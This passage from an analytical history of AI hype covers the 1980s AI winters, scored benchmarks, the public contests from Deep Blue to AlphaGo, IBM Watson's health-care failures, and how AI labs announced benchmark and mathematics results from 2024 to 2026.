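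The few predictions from this period that gave a date for human-level AI also had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser's collection contains two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated the growth of computer power to predict when machines would match it.

The Fifth Generation project is an awkward case for Muehlhauser's view because its goals went well beyond narrow programs. But a company that bought an expert system to process orders wasn't counting on human-level AI, and it could check its accounts to decide whether to keep the system.

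The two winters are therefore weak evidence for a rule that predictions of human-level AI lead to funding collapses. Only the first might fit that rule, and Haigh doubts that winter happened at all. The second is better evidence of what happens when companies buy a technology faster than they learn what it costs to run. Predicting a third winter because there have already been two means extrapolating from two cases with different promises, different buyers and partly different causes.

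### What survived

Senator says that other software absorbed expert-system technology. Oracle and other database makers added rule processing to their products, so customers could use it without buying a separate AI system. AI programmers' techniques also influenced object-oriented programming, a way of organising software that later became very common. Other researchers tried to avoid the cost of writing rules by having programs learn from data or reuse solutions to past cases.

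Companies kept deploying AI through the winter. In 1989 AAAI started a conference that accepted only applications already in use. Senator counts 30 papers in the first year, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996. The organisers' standards may have changed, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much AI companies were using, but they suggest that use declined without stopping.

Senator's main lesson is that AI researchers should be careful about their claims, because excitement unsupported by careful analysis brought on the winter. That is good advice, but Drew McDermott had given much the same advice in 1984. Funders could be more effective by changing how researchers had to prove their claims.

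### Scored evaluations as a remedy for hype

The linguist Mark Liberman traces this change to research on speech recognition. John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, attacked the field in 1969, writing that glamour and deceit blinded those who took money for speech recognition as much as those who gave it. DARPA still funded speech research from 1971 to 1976 and set targets for it. One system nearly met them, partly because its builders had given it a lot of information about what a speaker might say. But the teams' systems were hard to compare because they had been developed on different subjects with different sentences.

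In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a manager at DARPA, designed a new speech programme to answer Pierce's criticism. Liberman calls the approach the common task method. It works like this:

1. The funder defines a task and gives every team the same recordings to develop its system with.
2. A neutral body keeps other recordings back for the test. For DARPA this was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
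3. Every team runs its system on the test recordings, and the neutral body scores the results with a formula that everyone knows in advance.
4. The teams meet, compare scores and explain their methods to one another.

For speech, the usual score is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ number of words actually spoken

If a speaker says "show all ships near the port" and the system prints "show tall ships near port", one of the six spoken words is wrong and another is missing, so the error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

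Teams in Wayne's programme didn't see the test recordings in advance, which would have made a demonstration like the one in 1954 much harder to stage. Funders could also compare error rates from year to year on the same kind of test, without having to trust researchers' accounts of their progress. Some researchers disliked the constant testing, but according to Liberman it persuaded DARPA to resume and continue funding speech research.

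Benchmarks became popular with funders partly as a remedy for hype. In a 2024 history based on interviews and an analysis of AI papers, the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that until the late 1980s, AI researchers judged progress much as other scientists did, through peer review and agreement about theory. After the funding cuts, the American government redirected researchers towards measurable progress on tasks with military or commercial uses. A shared score made it obvious which methods worked and let newcomers contribute without first learning a school's theories. Koch and Peterson think it also discouraged researchers from exploring ideas that might take years to beat the best existing score.

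## Case reports: public contests from Deep Blue to AlphaGo

While specialists compared error rates, most other people learned about AI from contests between machines and human champions. A contest is better evidence than a demonstration like the one in 1954, because the machine's makers don't control everything it will face. The results of the five contests below were all genuine, but some were much better guides than others to what AI would do next.

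| Contest | Organiser and purpose | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, 1997 | IBM, to test and publicise its computers | Six games of chess against the world champion | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ |
| Driving challenges, 2004, 2005 and 2007 | DARPA, to speed up work on unmanned military vehicles | Drive through a desert, and later a mock town, with nobody aboard | No vehicle finished in 2004, five did in 2005 and six in 2007 |
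| Watson on *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | IBM, to advance and publicise its work on answering questions | Answer general-knowledge clues against two champions | Watson won $77,147 and its opponents $24,000 and $21,600 |
| ImageNet, 2012 | University researchers, to compare image-recognition methods | Identify the object in a photograph from 1,000 categories | The winner had an error rate of 15.3%, the next team 26.2% |
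| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | Google DeepMind, to test and publicise its learning methods | Five games of Go against one of the best players in the world | AlphaGo won 4–1 |

IBM and DeepMind picked games that suited their research, and they could wait to hold a match until they thought their machines were ready. DARPA and the ImageNet researchers instead set a task and a date for many competing teams.

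### Deep Blue

Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, using 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. It scored each position with a formula that its programmers had adjusted with help from grandmasters. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. After the 1997 match he asked for a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine.

Deep Blue could not play even a simpler board game without a new program, so its win disproved the old belief that mastering chess required general intelligence.

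After Deep Blue's win, some observers underestimated what other programs could do. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. His estimate had some basis, because the number of possible move sequences grows much faster in Go than in chess. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Deep Blue's method was hopeless for Go, but the estimate left too little room for someone finding a different method, such as the one AlphaGo used to win 19 years later.

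### The driving challenges

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. DARPA offered prizes to attract engineers to the problem. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered a little over 7 miles of a desert course about 140 miles long. Nineteen months later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won $2 million. In 2007 six of eleven teams finished a 60-mile course through a mock town, obeying traffic rules among human-driven cars.

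The mock town had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and DARPA had given the teams a digital map, so driving was further from solved than it looked after the distance record had risen eighteenfold in nineteen months. A 60-mile course also provides very little evidence about safety, because Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every death on the road. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers by this measure. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had reached 171 million miles by the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner.

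Google hired engineers from the winning teams and began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Over the next ten years, several companies gave dates:

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo took its first public passengers in 2017, with safety drivers, and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
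| Ford, 2016: a car without a steering wheel for ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing the driving system, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| General Motors, 2017: a large robotaxi service in 2019 | The company postponed the launch and stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
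| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with employees in the cars |

Robotaxis are now an ordinary service in some places. Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, later put the number of markets at 15. It also reported that weekly paid rides had grown from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. Waymo's fleet had only a little over 3,000 vehicles at the end of 2025, a small fraction of the million Musk promised for 2020.

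Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on course to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, repeated the target in February (Claims Journal, 2026). This promise had more support than the earlier ones. Rides had grown tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, doubling every 6.6 months, and at that rate they would have reached a million a week in October. But the forecasting site FutureSearch reported that a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November. It also found that weekly driverless miles had risen from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. If rides grew as fast as miles, Waymo was providing about 770,000 a week, well short of the target with five weeks left.

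The DARPA challenges were good evidence that cars would eventually be able to drive themselves, but not for any of the dates in the table. Those dates depended on how long engineers would need to deal with rare and dangerous situations that the courses didn't include.

### Watson's quiz and IBM's advertising

On the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue and the first contestant to press a buzzer gets to respond. IBM's Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and scored each one on many measures, such as whether it was the right kind of thing and whether it appeared near the words of the clue. It combined these scores into a confidence level for each answer, using weights learned from past clues, and pressed the buzzer only if the highest confidence level was above a threshold. IBM's researchers had found that about 95% of the correct responses in a sample of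 clues were titles of Wikipedia articles. Watson's task was therefore mostly to find the right title, which was still difficult when the clues contained puns and riddles.

About 15 million people watched Watson win, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, and AI experts called the victory more extraordinary than Deep Blue's. Their view was reasonable, because understanding a clue in ordinary English was a less well-defined problem than chess.

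The next day IBM ran an advertisement saying it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* summarises a 2021 New York Times report on the following years. David Ferrucci, the scientist who had proposed Watson, says he warned colleagues that it was built to find word patterns and predict answers, and was not an all-purpose answer box. Martin Kohn, a chief medical scientist at IBM Research, suggested starting with a narrow task, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called health care the company's "moon shot".

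IBM had strong commercial reasons to be ambitious. Its revenue fell for 21 quarters in a row, and it valued the market for AI in health care at $200 billion. It advertised Watson with Serena Williams, Bob Dylan and Jon Hamm. Science-Based Medicine describes press coverage of Watson's move into cancer care as overwhelmingly positive, with little examination of whether the system could help patients.

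*Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017) reported that some large companies found the Watson IBM sold to be a set of technologies they would have to join together and supply with data, not the single machine that had won a quiz. *Ouch*, a linguist's post on Language Log, describes a Watson sales representative assigned to autism who wanted to sell a system for analysing diagnostic interviews. The linguist had tried IBM's speech technology on such recordings and knew that it could not reliably tell who was speaking. He concluded that most of IBM's researchers understood the technology's limits but the company's managers did not, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict.

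### The MD Anderson project

In 2012 the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center hired IBM to build an "Oncology Expert Advisor". It was meant to read patients' records and the medical literature, recommend treatments and match patients to clinical trials. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the project began with leukaemia and later moved to lung cancer. IBM ended its support in September 2016, and doctors never used the system to treat patients.

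Reports put the cost at either $39 million or $62 million. The smaller figure is what MD Anderson paid IBM. The larger one also includes nearly $23 million for the consulting firm PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan for selling the system, according to Ars Technica's account of a university audit, carried by MacSurfer. The trade publication CIO reports almost $40 million for IBM and over $21 million for PwC. By either account, more than a third of the money went to PwC. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) puts the total at $62.1 million.

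The auditors examined the project's contracts and payments and gave no opinion on the science. Their audit therefore can't show that Watson didn't work, though people often cite the project as proof of that. The auditors found that MD Anderson had awarded most of the contracts without proper competition and had paid invoices whether or not it received the services. Staff told them that a pilot test on lung cancer had reached nearly 90% accuracy. The hospital then changed its medical records system, and nobody updated Watson to work with the new one.

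Lynda Chin, who led the project, told the medical news site STAT about more basic problems, which a better-managed project would also have faced. Medical records are full of abbreviations, mistakes and individual writing styles, and teaching a machine to read them was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which small groups responded to which treatment, and hospitals had no good way of combining their data.

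### How Watson for Oncology learned

IBM had more success selling a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which it developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. STAT investigated the product in 2017, and Scientific American republished the article as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the program listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) or red (not recommended), with supporting articles. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient.

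Watson learned its treatment recommendations from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who decided what it should recommend for patients with particular characteristics. It did not learn from whether patients lived or died. The literature search only supplied supporting articles, though customers could easily suppose that the recommendations came from the literature. Reporters watched three of the doctors and five IBM engineers train the program for bladder cancer. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, there was little evidence for any of the options, but the doctors still had to rate each one by colour.

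Some users misunderstood this. The head of a New Jersey hospital group told STAT that Watson's database contained the most effective treatments from around the world. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health business, said the sheer amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

The published studies mostly measured concordance, or how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers in some countries but only about 33% in an unpublished study in Denmark, where the hospital decided not to buy Watson. Concordance is a poor measure of quality because a program could score 100% by copying the doctors, without improving anyone's treatment, and would score lower if it corrected their mistakes. The Danish doctors thought Watson relied too much on American studies, but the low agreement doesn't show whether they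 or Watson were right.

In 2018 STAT obtained slides that Andrew Norden, a deputy health chief at IBM, had presented to colleagues the previous summer. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

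The slides mentioned no harm to patients, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab case came from testing. It also defended the invented cases on the grounds that old records reflect old standards of care. That argument is reasonable, but IBM still said on its website in February 2017 that Watson analysed patients' data against "thousands of historical cases".

The slides are unusually good evidence about hype because they show what people inside IBM told each other while the company was selling Watson. In June 2017 DiSanzo told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away. The same month, Norden's slides said that the concordance studies' design made negative findings unlikely and that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best". Yet Norden dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, comparing it to a randomised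 trial of parachutes. Theories of sincere belief don't easily explain the difference between what IBM's executives heard in private and what customers heard.

Some hospitals did find the program useful. A hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists, and its general doctors followed Watson's advice almost every time. Expert advice may well have helped them, but this was a far smaller achievement than discovering new treatments. By IBM's count, hospitals using Watson for Oncology grew from more than 50 in 2017 to 230 in 2018, but IBM later discontinued the program.

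In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that IBM had agreed to sell it data and software from Watson Health. Miliard, in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to Francisco Partners*, cites a Bloomberg report that the price was more than $1 billion. Much of Watson Health consisted of companies IBM had bought, including Truven, a health data firm that alone had cost $2.6 billion. The deal left out the core Watson technology, as Ridley notes in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, so the price is weak evidence of what Watson's AI was worth. IBM kept selling Watson for jobs such as customer service, and in 2021 it claimed 40,000 customers.

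### What the quiz left out

A careful viewer in 2011 could have noticed several differences between *Jeopardy!* and cancer treatment without knowing how Watson worked:

- A quiz clue has one short answer that everyone accepts. Good cancer doctors often disagree, especially after a first treatment has failed.
- Quiz writers make sure that a clue contains enough information. A medical record may leave out the most important fact or contain it in an abbreviation that only one department uses.
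- A contestant can stay silent when unsure, but a patient still needs a treatment. Watson could also afford mistakes on television. It answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities and still won easily.
- Quiz answers rarely change. Mark Kris, who led the training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that one conference presentation had changed treatment for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week, and that Watson took much longer to update.
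- Past clues come with their correct answers, so IBM's engineers could measure every change they made. Doctors may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, and even then they don't know what would have happened with another one.

Watson could still be useful to doctors. Searching thousands of papers for relevant passages resembles the quiz much more than choosing a treatment does, and IBM and the University of North Carolina eventually settled on a similar use in cancer genetics. That product wasn't useful or flexible enough to sell well either, so a product may fail commercially even if its task resembles the contest.

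### ImageNet in 2012

The ImageNet competition, which was not televised, began in 2010. Fei-Fei Li and other university researchers had collected millions of photographs from the internet and paid online workers to label them. They gave competing teams about 1.2 million labelled photographs and kept the labels of the test photographs secret, much as in DARPA's speech programme. A system could make five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

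The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reached 15.3%, making 42% fewer errors than the next-best team. They used neural networks with many layers, which nobody knew how to train in the 1960s, and trained them on graphics cards made for video games. The team trained some of these networks on extra photographs, but reached 16.4% using only the supplied ones.

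Many researchers correctly concluded that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would work for other kinds of recognition too. Most of the leading teams switched to it within a year, and the winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. Researchers later questioned how well such scores carried over to new photographs. With some further training, the same networks also located objects in pictures much better than earlier programs had.

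Even this sound inference led to an overextrapolation. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Reading scans is only part of their work, and a network that does well on one hospital's scans can do worse on another's. Hinton understood deep learning as well as anyone, but predicting its effect on radiologists also required knowing how hospitals work.

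### AlphaGo

Go has too many possible sequences of moves to search them all, so AlphaGo learned which ones to ignore. DeepMind trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict good moves, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. A second network estimated who was winning. AlphaGo then searched ahead only through moves that the networks rated as promising.

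Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo by at least 4–1. He had seen its games from October 2015, when it beat the European champion 5–0, and judged correctly that this version was weaker than he was. But DeepMind had five more months to improve AlphaGo before the match, and Lee lost to the newer version.

Most observers concluded either that a machine with something like intuition would soon master other fields or that Go was just another board game. DeepMind's next programs supported a position between the two. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, so its method was far more general than Deep Blue's. But it relied on playing millions of games with exact rules and a clear winner, which isn't possible when treating hospital patients. Developers now train language models in a related way on problems whose answers a computer can check, so part of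 the method did spread beyond games.

AlphaGo's fame can also make later successes look more closely related to it than they are. By 2017 DeepMind was working with London hospitals to detect eye disease. Its program AlphaFold later predicted the structures of proteins, work for which two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Both projects used deep learning, as AlphaGo did, but neither used its method of learning by playing against itself. Go programs also remained unreliable after they could beat champions. In 2023 an amateur beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games with a simple strategy that another program had discovered.

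### How an observer could have told ImageNet from Watson

An observer at the end of 2012 did not need hindsight to trust the ImageNet result more than Watson's. Three kinds of evidence were already available or soon would be:

1. **Open methods.** The Toronto team published a description of its network and released the code. IBM's researchers also published papers about the quiz system, but outsiders couldn't run it, and IBM never opened Watson for Oncology to critical review by outside scientists.
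2. **Independent replication.** Other teams built similar networks and tested them in the 2013 competition, with the organisers doing the scoring. Nearly all the studies of Watson for Oncology had a paying customer or IBM staff behind them.
3. **Transfer to other tasks.** By late 2012 research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM itself had found that deep networks improved speech recognition. Members of Hinton's group had also used them to win a contest on predicting the effects of drug molecules. When IBM announced its plans for medicine, Watson's main success was still a quiz.

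Transfer is the most informative of the three when the new task has its own scoring, because a method that depends on quirks of the first contest will probably fail at the new one. Viewers of *Jeopardy!* could have asked IBM to test Watson on questions about real patients whose outcomes an independent hospital had kept secret. A good result would have justified much of the excitement. Even if Watson had done badly, the test would have cost far less than $62 million.

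These checks have limits. A company can keep a general method secret, so failing the first two means only that outsiders know less. The driving challenges would have done well on all three, since several teams published their methods and finished the course, but this did not indicate how many years a commercial service would take. The right checks are also easier to pick in hindsight.

### Which contests people remember

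These five contests are not a fair sample, because people remember contests that had a dramatic result or sequel. Few people outside the field now discuss the following three contests. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to the team that best predicted its customers' film ratings, but it never used the full winning system because the extra accuracy wasn't worth the engineering work. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four professional poker players, and in 2018 IBM held public debates between people and a machine called Project Debater.

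Millions of people watched Watson before anyone knew what it would lead to, whereas most people heard about the 2012 ImageNet competition only after deep learning had succeeded. Few people remember who won in 2010 or 2011. If the methods that won in those years had succeeded as deep learning did, writers would now describe one of those years as the turning point.

One clear success and one clear failure among these contests therefore don't show that half of all such results are good signs. Similarly, the famous failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s don't show how often researchers were wrong.

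## Case reports: laboratory announcements from 2024 to 2026

Anyone who watched Watson or AlphaGo compete could see who won. Since 2024, AI companies have publicised their progress mainly by announcing test scores and, more recently, mathematical proofs. Readers depend on the company, or whoever ran the test, to explain how the model got its result. Sometimes the most important conditions became widely known only months later, after many people had decided what the result meant.

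### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, which it had not yet released. One of the model's two most striking scores was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

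ARC Prize ran the test itself, on 100 unpublished puzzles, so the result was much better evidence than a company's own figure. But by ARC Prize's later estimates, o3 cost $26 per puzzle in the cheaper run and $4,560 in the other, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was fair, since the puzzles exist for that purpose, but ARC Prize had no version without this training to test, so nobody could tell how much it had helped.

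ARC Prize called o3's result a genuine breakthrough but said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December, with less computing power and adjustments for use in chat products. It had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles. The December score was good evidence of what OpenAI's methods could do with enough money, but it did not reliably indicate how the model released to customers four months later would perform.

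At its high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and failed or ran out of time on the rest. It got 82% of those 37 right, but that figure was probably too high, because the puzzles it finished first tended to be the ones it got right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard because the model had returned too few answers.

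The second score was a little over 25% on FrontierMath, the set of unpublished mathematics problems that OpenAI had secretly paid for. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI also owned the 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The article also reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

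Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got 10%. *Nobody's Perfect* lists Epoch's possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing, or an older set of 180 problems instead of the newer 290. Most people remembered only the 25% score, although Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in the December announcement that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing on each problem.

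None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, and later results make memorisation a poor explanation of the company's progress in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, when Epoch added this harder tier to FrontierMath, it withheld 20 of the 48 problems and their solutions from OpenAI. A model that had only memorised the other 28 could score at most 58%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on a corrected version of the tier. If Epoch held back a similar share of that version, Astra must have solved problems whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

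The FrontierMath case was also not typical of companies' reported scores. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, most of the scores developers reported were close to Epoch AI's own measurements.

### Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. About a tenth of the students won gold.

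OpenAI asked three former Olympiad medallists to mark its proofs separately and then agree on the score. It also published the proofs, so other mathematicians could check them. DeepMind had arranged for the Olympiad's own coordinators to mark its proofs, and the Olympiad's president confirmed the result. OpenAI announced first, and some people at the contest complained that this had drawn attention away from the students.

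Both companies said that their models worked within the students' time limit, in ordinary language and without internet access. In 2024, by contrast, DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard only after people had translated the problems into a formal language, and they took up to three days on some problems. Neither company said how much computing power it had used in 2025. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team of students would also do much better if they could work on a problem together and submit only their best attempt.

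Independent researchers couldn't test the two winning models, but MathArena, a project that runs models on new contest problems, gave the same six problems to several public models. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 points, too few even for a bronze medal. Two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, then built a harness that made Gemini 2.5 Pro check and repair its own proofs, and reported that it solved five of the six problems. The public models were therefore closer to gold than their first scores suggested, though Huang and Yang judged the proofs themselves.

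The announcements justified expecting more from language models in mathematics, especially as forecasters had thought gold by 2025 unlikely. They were weaker evidence about the models' ability to do research, because contest problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, while a research problem may have no short solution, or none at all.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of these problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives the sequence of posts.

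The site listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers, some presumably obscure, that already solved the ten problems. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. According to Marcus, Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, had made a similar claim to 100,000 viewers and tried to retreat from it the next day. OpenAI could have accurately announced that GPT-5 had done something useful by finding papers that even Bloom, who maintained the list, had missed.

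AI systems soon began solving open problems, so it was also a mistake to conclude that they could only look up old proofs. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart, and Bloom helped verify the paper. On 1 August OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, three of them from Erdős's list. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the company released all ten proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Bloom, who had rejected the earlier claim about ten problems, called these results "big news".

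A Lean check removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. None of the ten papers had been peer reviewed when OpenAI announced them. OpenAI put the cost of the ten solutions at about $2,000. A reader would also want to know how many other problems the model failed to solve and how much those attempts cost.

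*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 important unsolved problems that Bloom chose. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none.

Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and Astra solved five problems at least once. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Luck also mattered, since Astra proved one conjecture in only one of three attempts, though it disproved another in all six. A company that announces only its successes can therefore make them look less expensive and more reliable than they are.

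The benchmark can also understate what a model can do, because writing a proof in Lean is a large task in itself. The unit-distance proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. OpenAI did not have to keep to Epoch's budget or report its failures, so the change from 2 problems to 17 in two months does not show an eightfold improvement. But Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this difficulty before August. Experts may have overlooked published solutions to one or two of the 17, as happened in 2025, but they are much less likely to have missed solutions to most of them.

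### Astra and the two harnesses

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished a full-length Pokémon game.

OpenAI found two problems in ARC Prize's harness that lowered Sol's score. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some short notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest parts. OpenAI's own harness avoided both problems and raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with an estimated 48% for the average human tester.

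ARC Prize had kept its harness simple so that it could compare companies' models under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with a simple harness. In September, it tested Astra with both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which lets a model use memory features like those OpenAI had asked for. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", and 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning set to "max". Using the adapter also cost less, because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same rules.

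The adapter result matters more to someone deciding whether to use Astra, since a customer can keep the memory features on. The better measure of progress between models is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, because both scores came from the standard harness. Even that comparison shows an eightfold rise in about two months, so the harness dispute is not a reason to dismiss Astra's improvement.

Live Science reports that a draft sent to news organisations before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's adapter results for the "max" and "high" settings, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the better run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University attribute such changes to "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under slightly different conditions and reporting the best result. The change hardly mattered for ARC-AGI-3, since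 all six adapter runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI also briefly changed Astra's reported rate of made-up answers from 4.2% to 2.0%, which matters more to customers.

Tests of other abilities showed much less progress. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Sol the same score on its general index, and Astra ranked lower than Sol on a test of tasks from 44 occupations. A model can become much better at unfamiliar games and mathematics without becoming better at office work, so these weaker results are compatible with OpenAI's, although Live Science says the two conflict. The weaker results are still a reason not to infer general ability from the ARC-AGI-3 score.

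### Company leaders on AGI

At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman went beyond giving a date and said that AGI's creation "might be about this model". He was guessing what people will say in a few years, and he left himself room to be wrong. Jensen Huang was less cautious. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* notes that he posted that AGI had arrived and added that 400,000 GPUs, the chips his company sells, were "coming online next".

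In January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. Two weeks later he complained that online hype was out of control, said OpenAI had not built AGI, and asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Investors and customers could cite his statements to support either high or low expectations.

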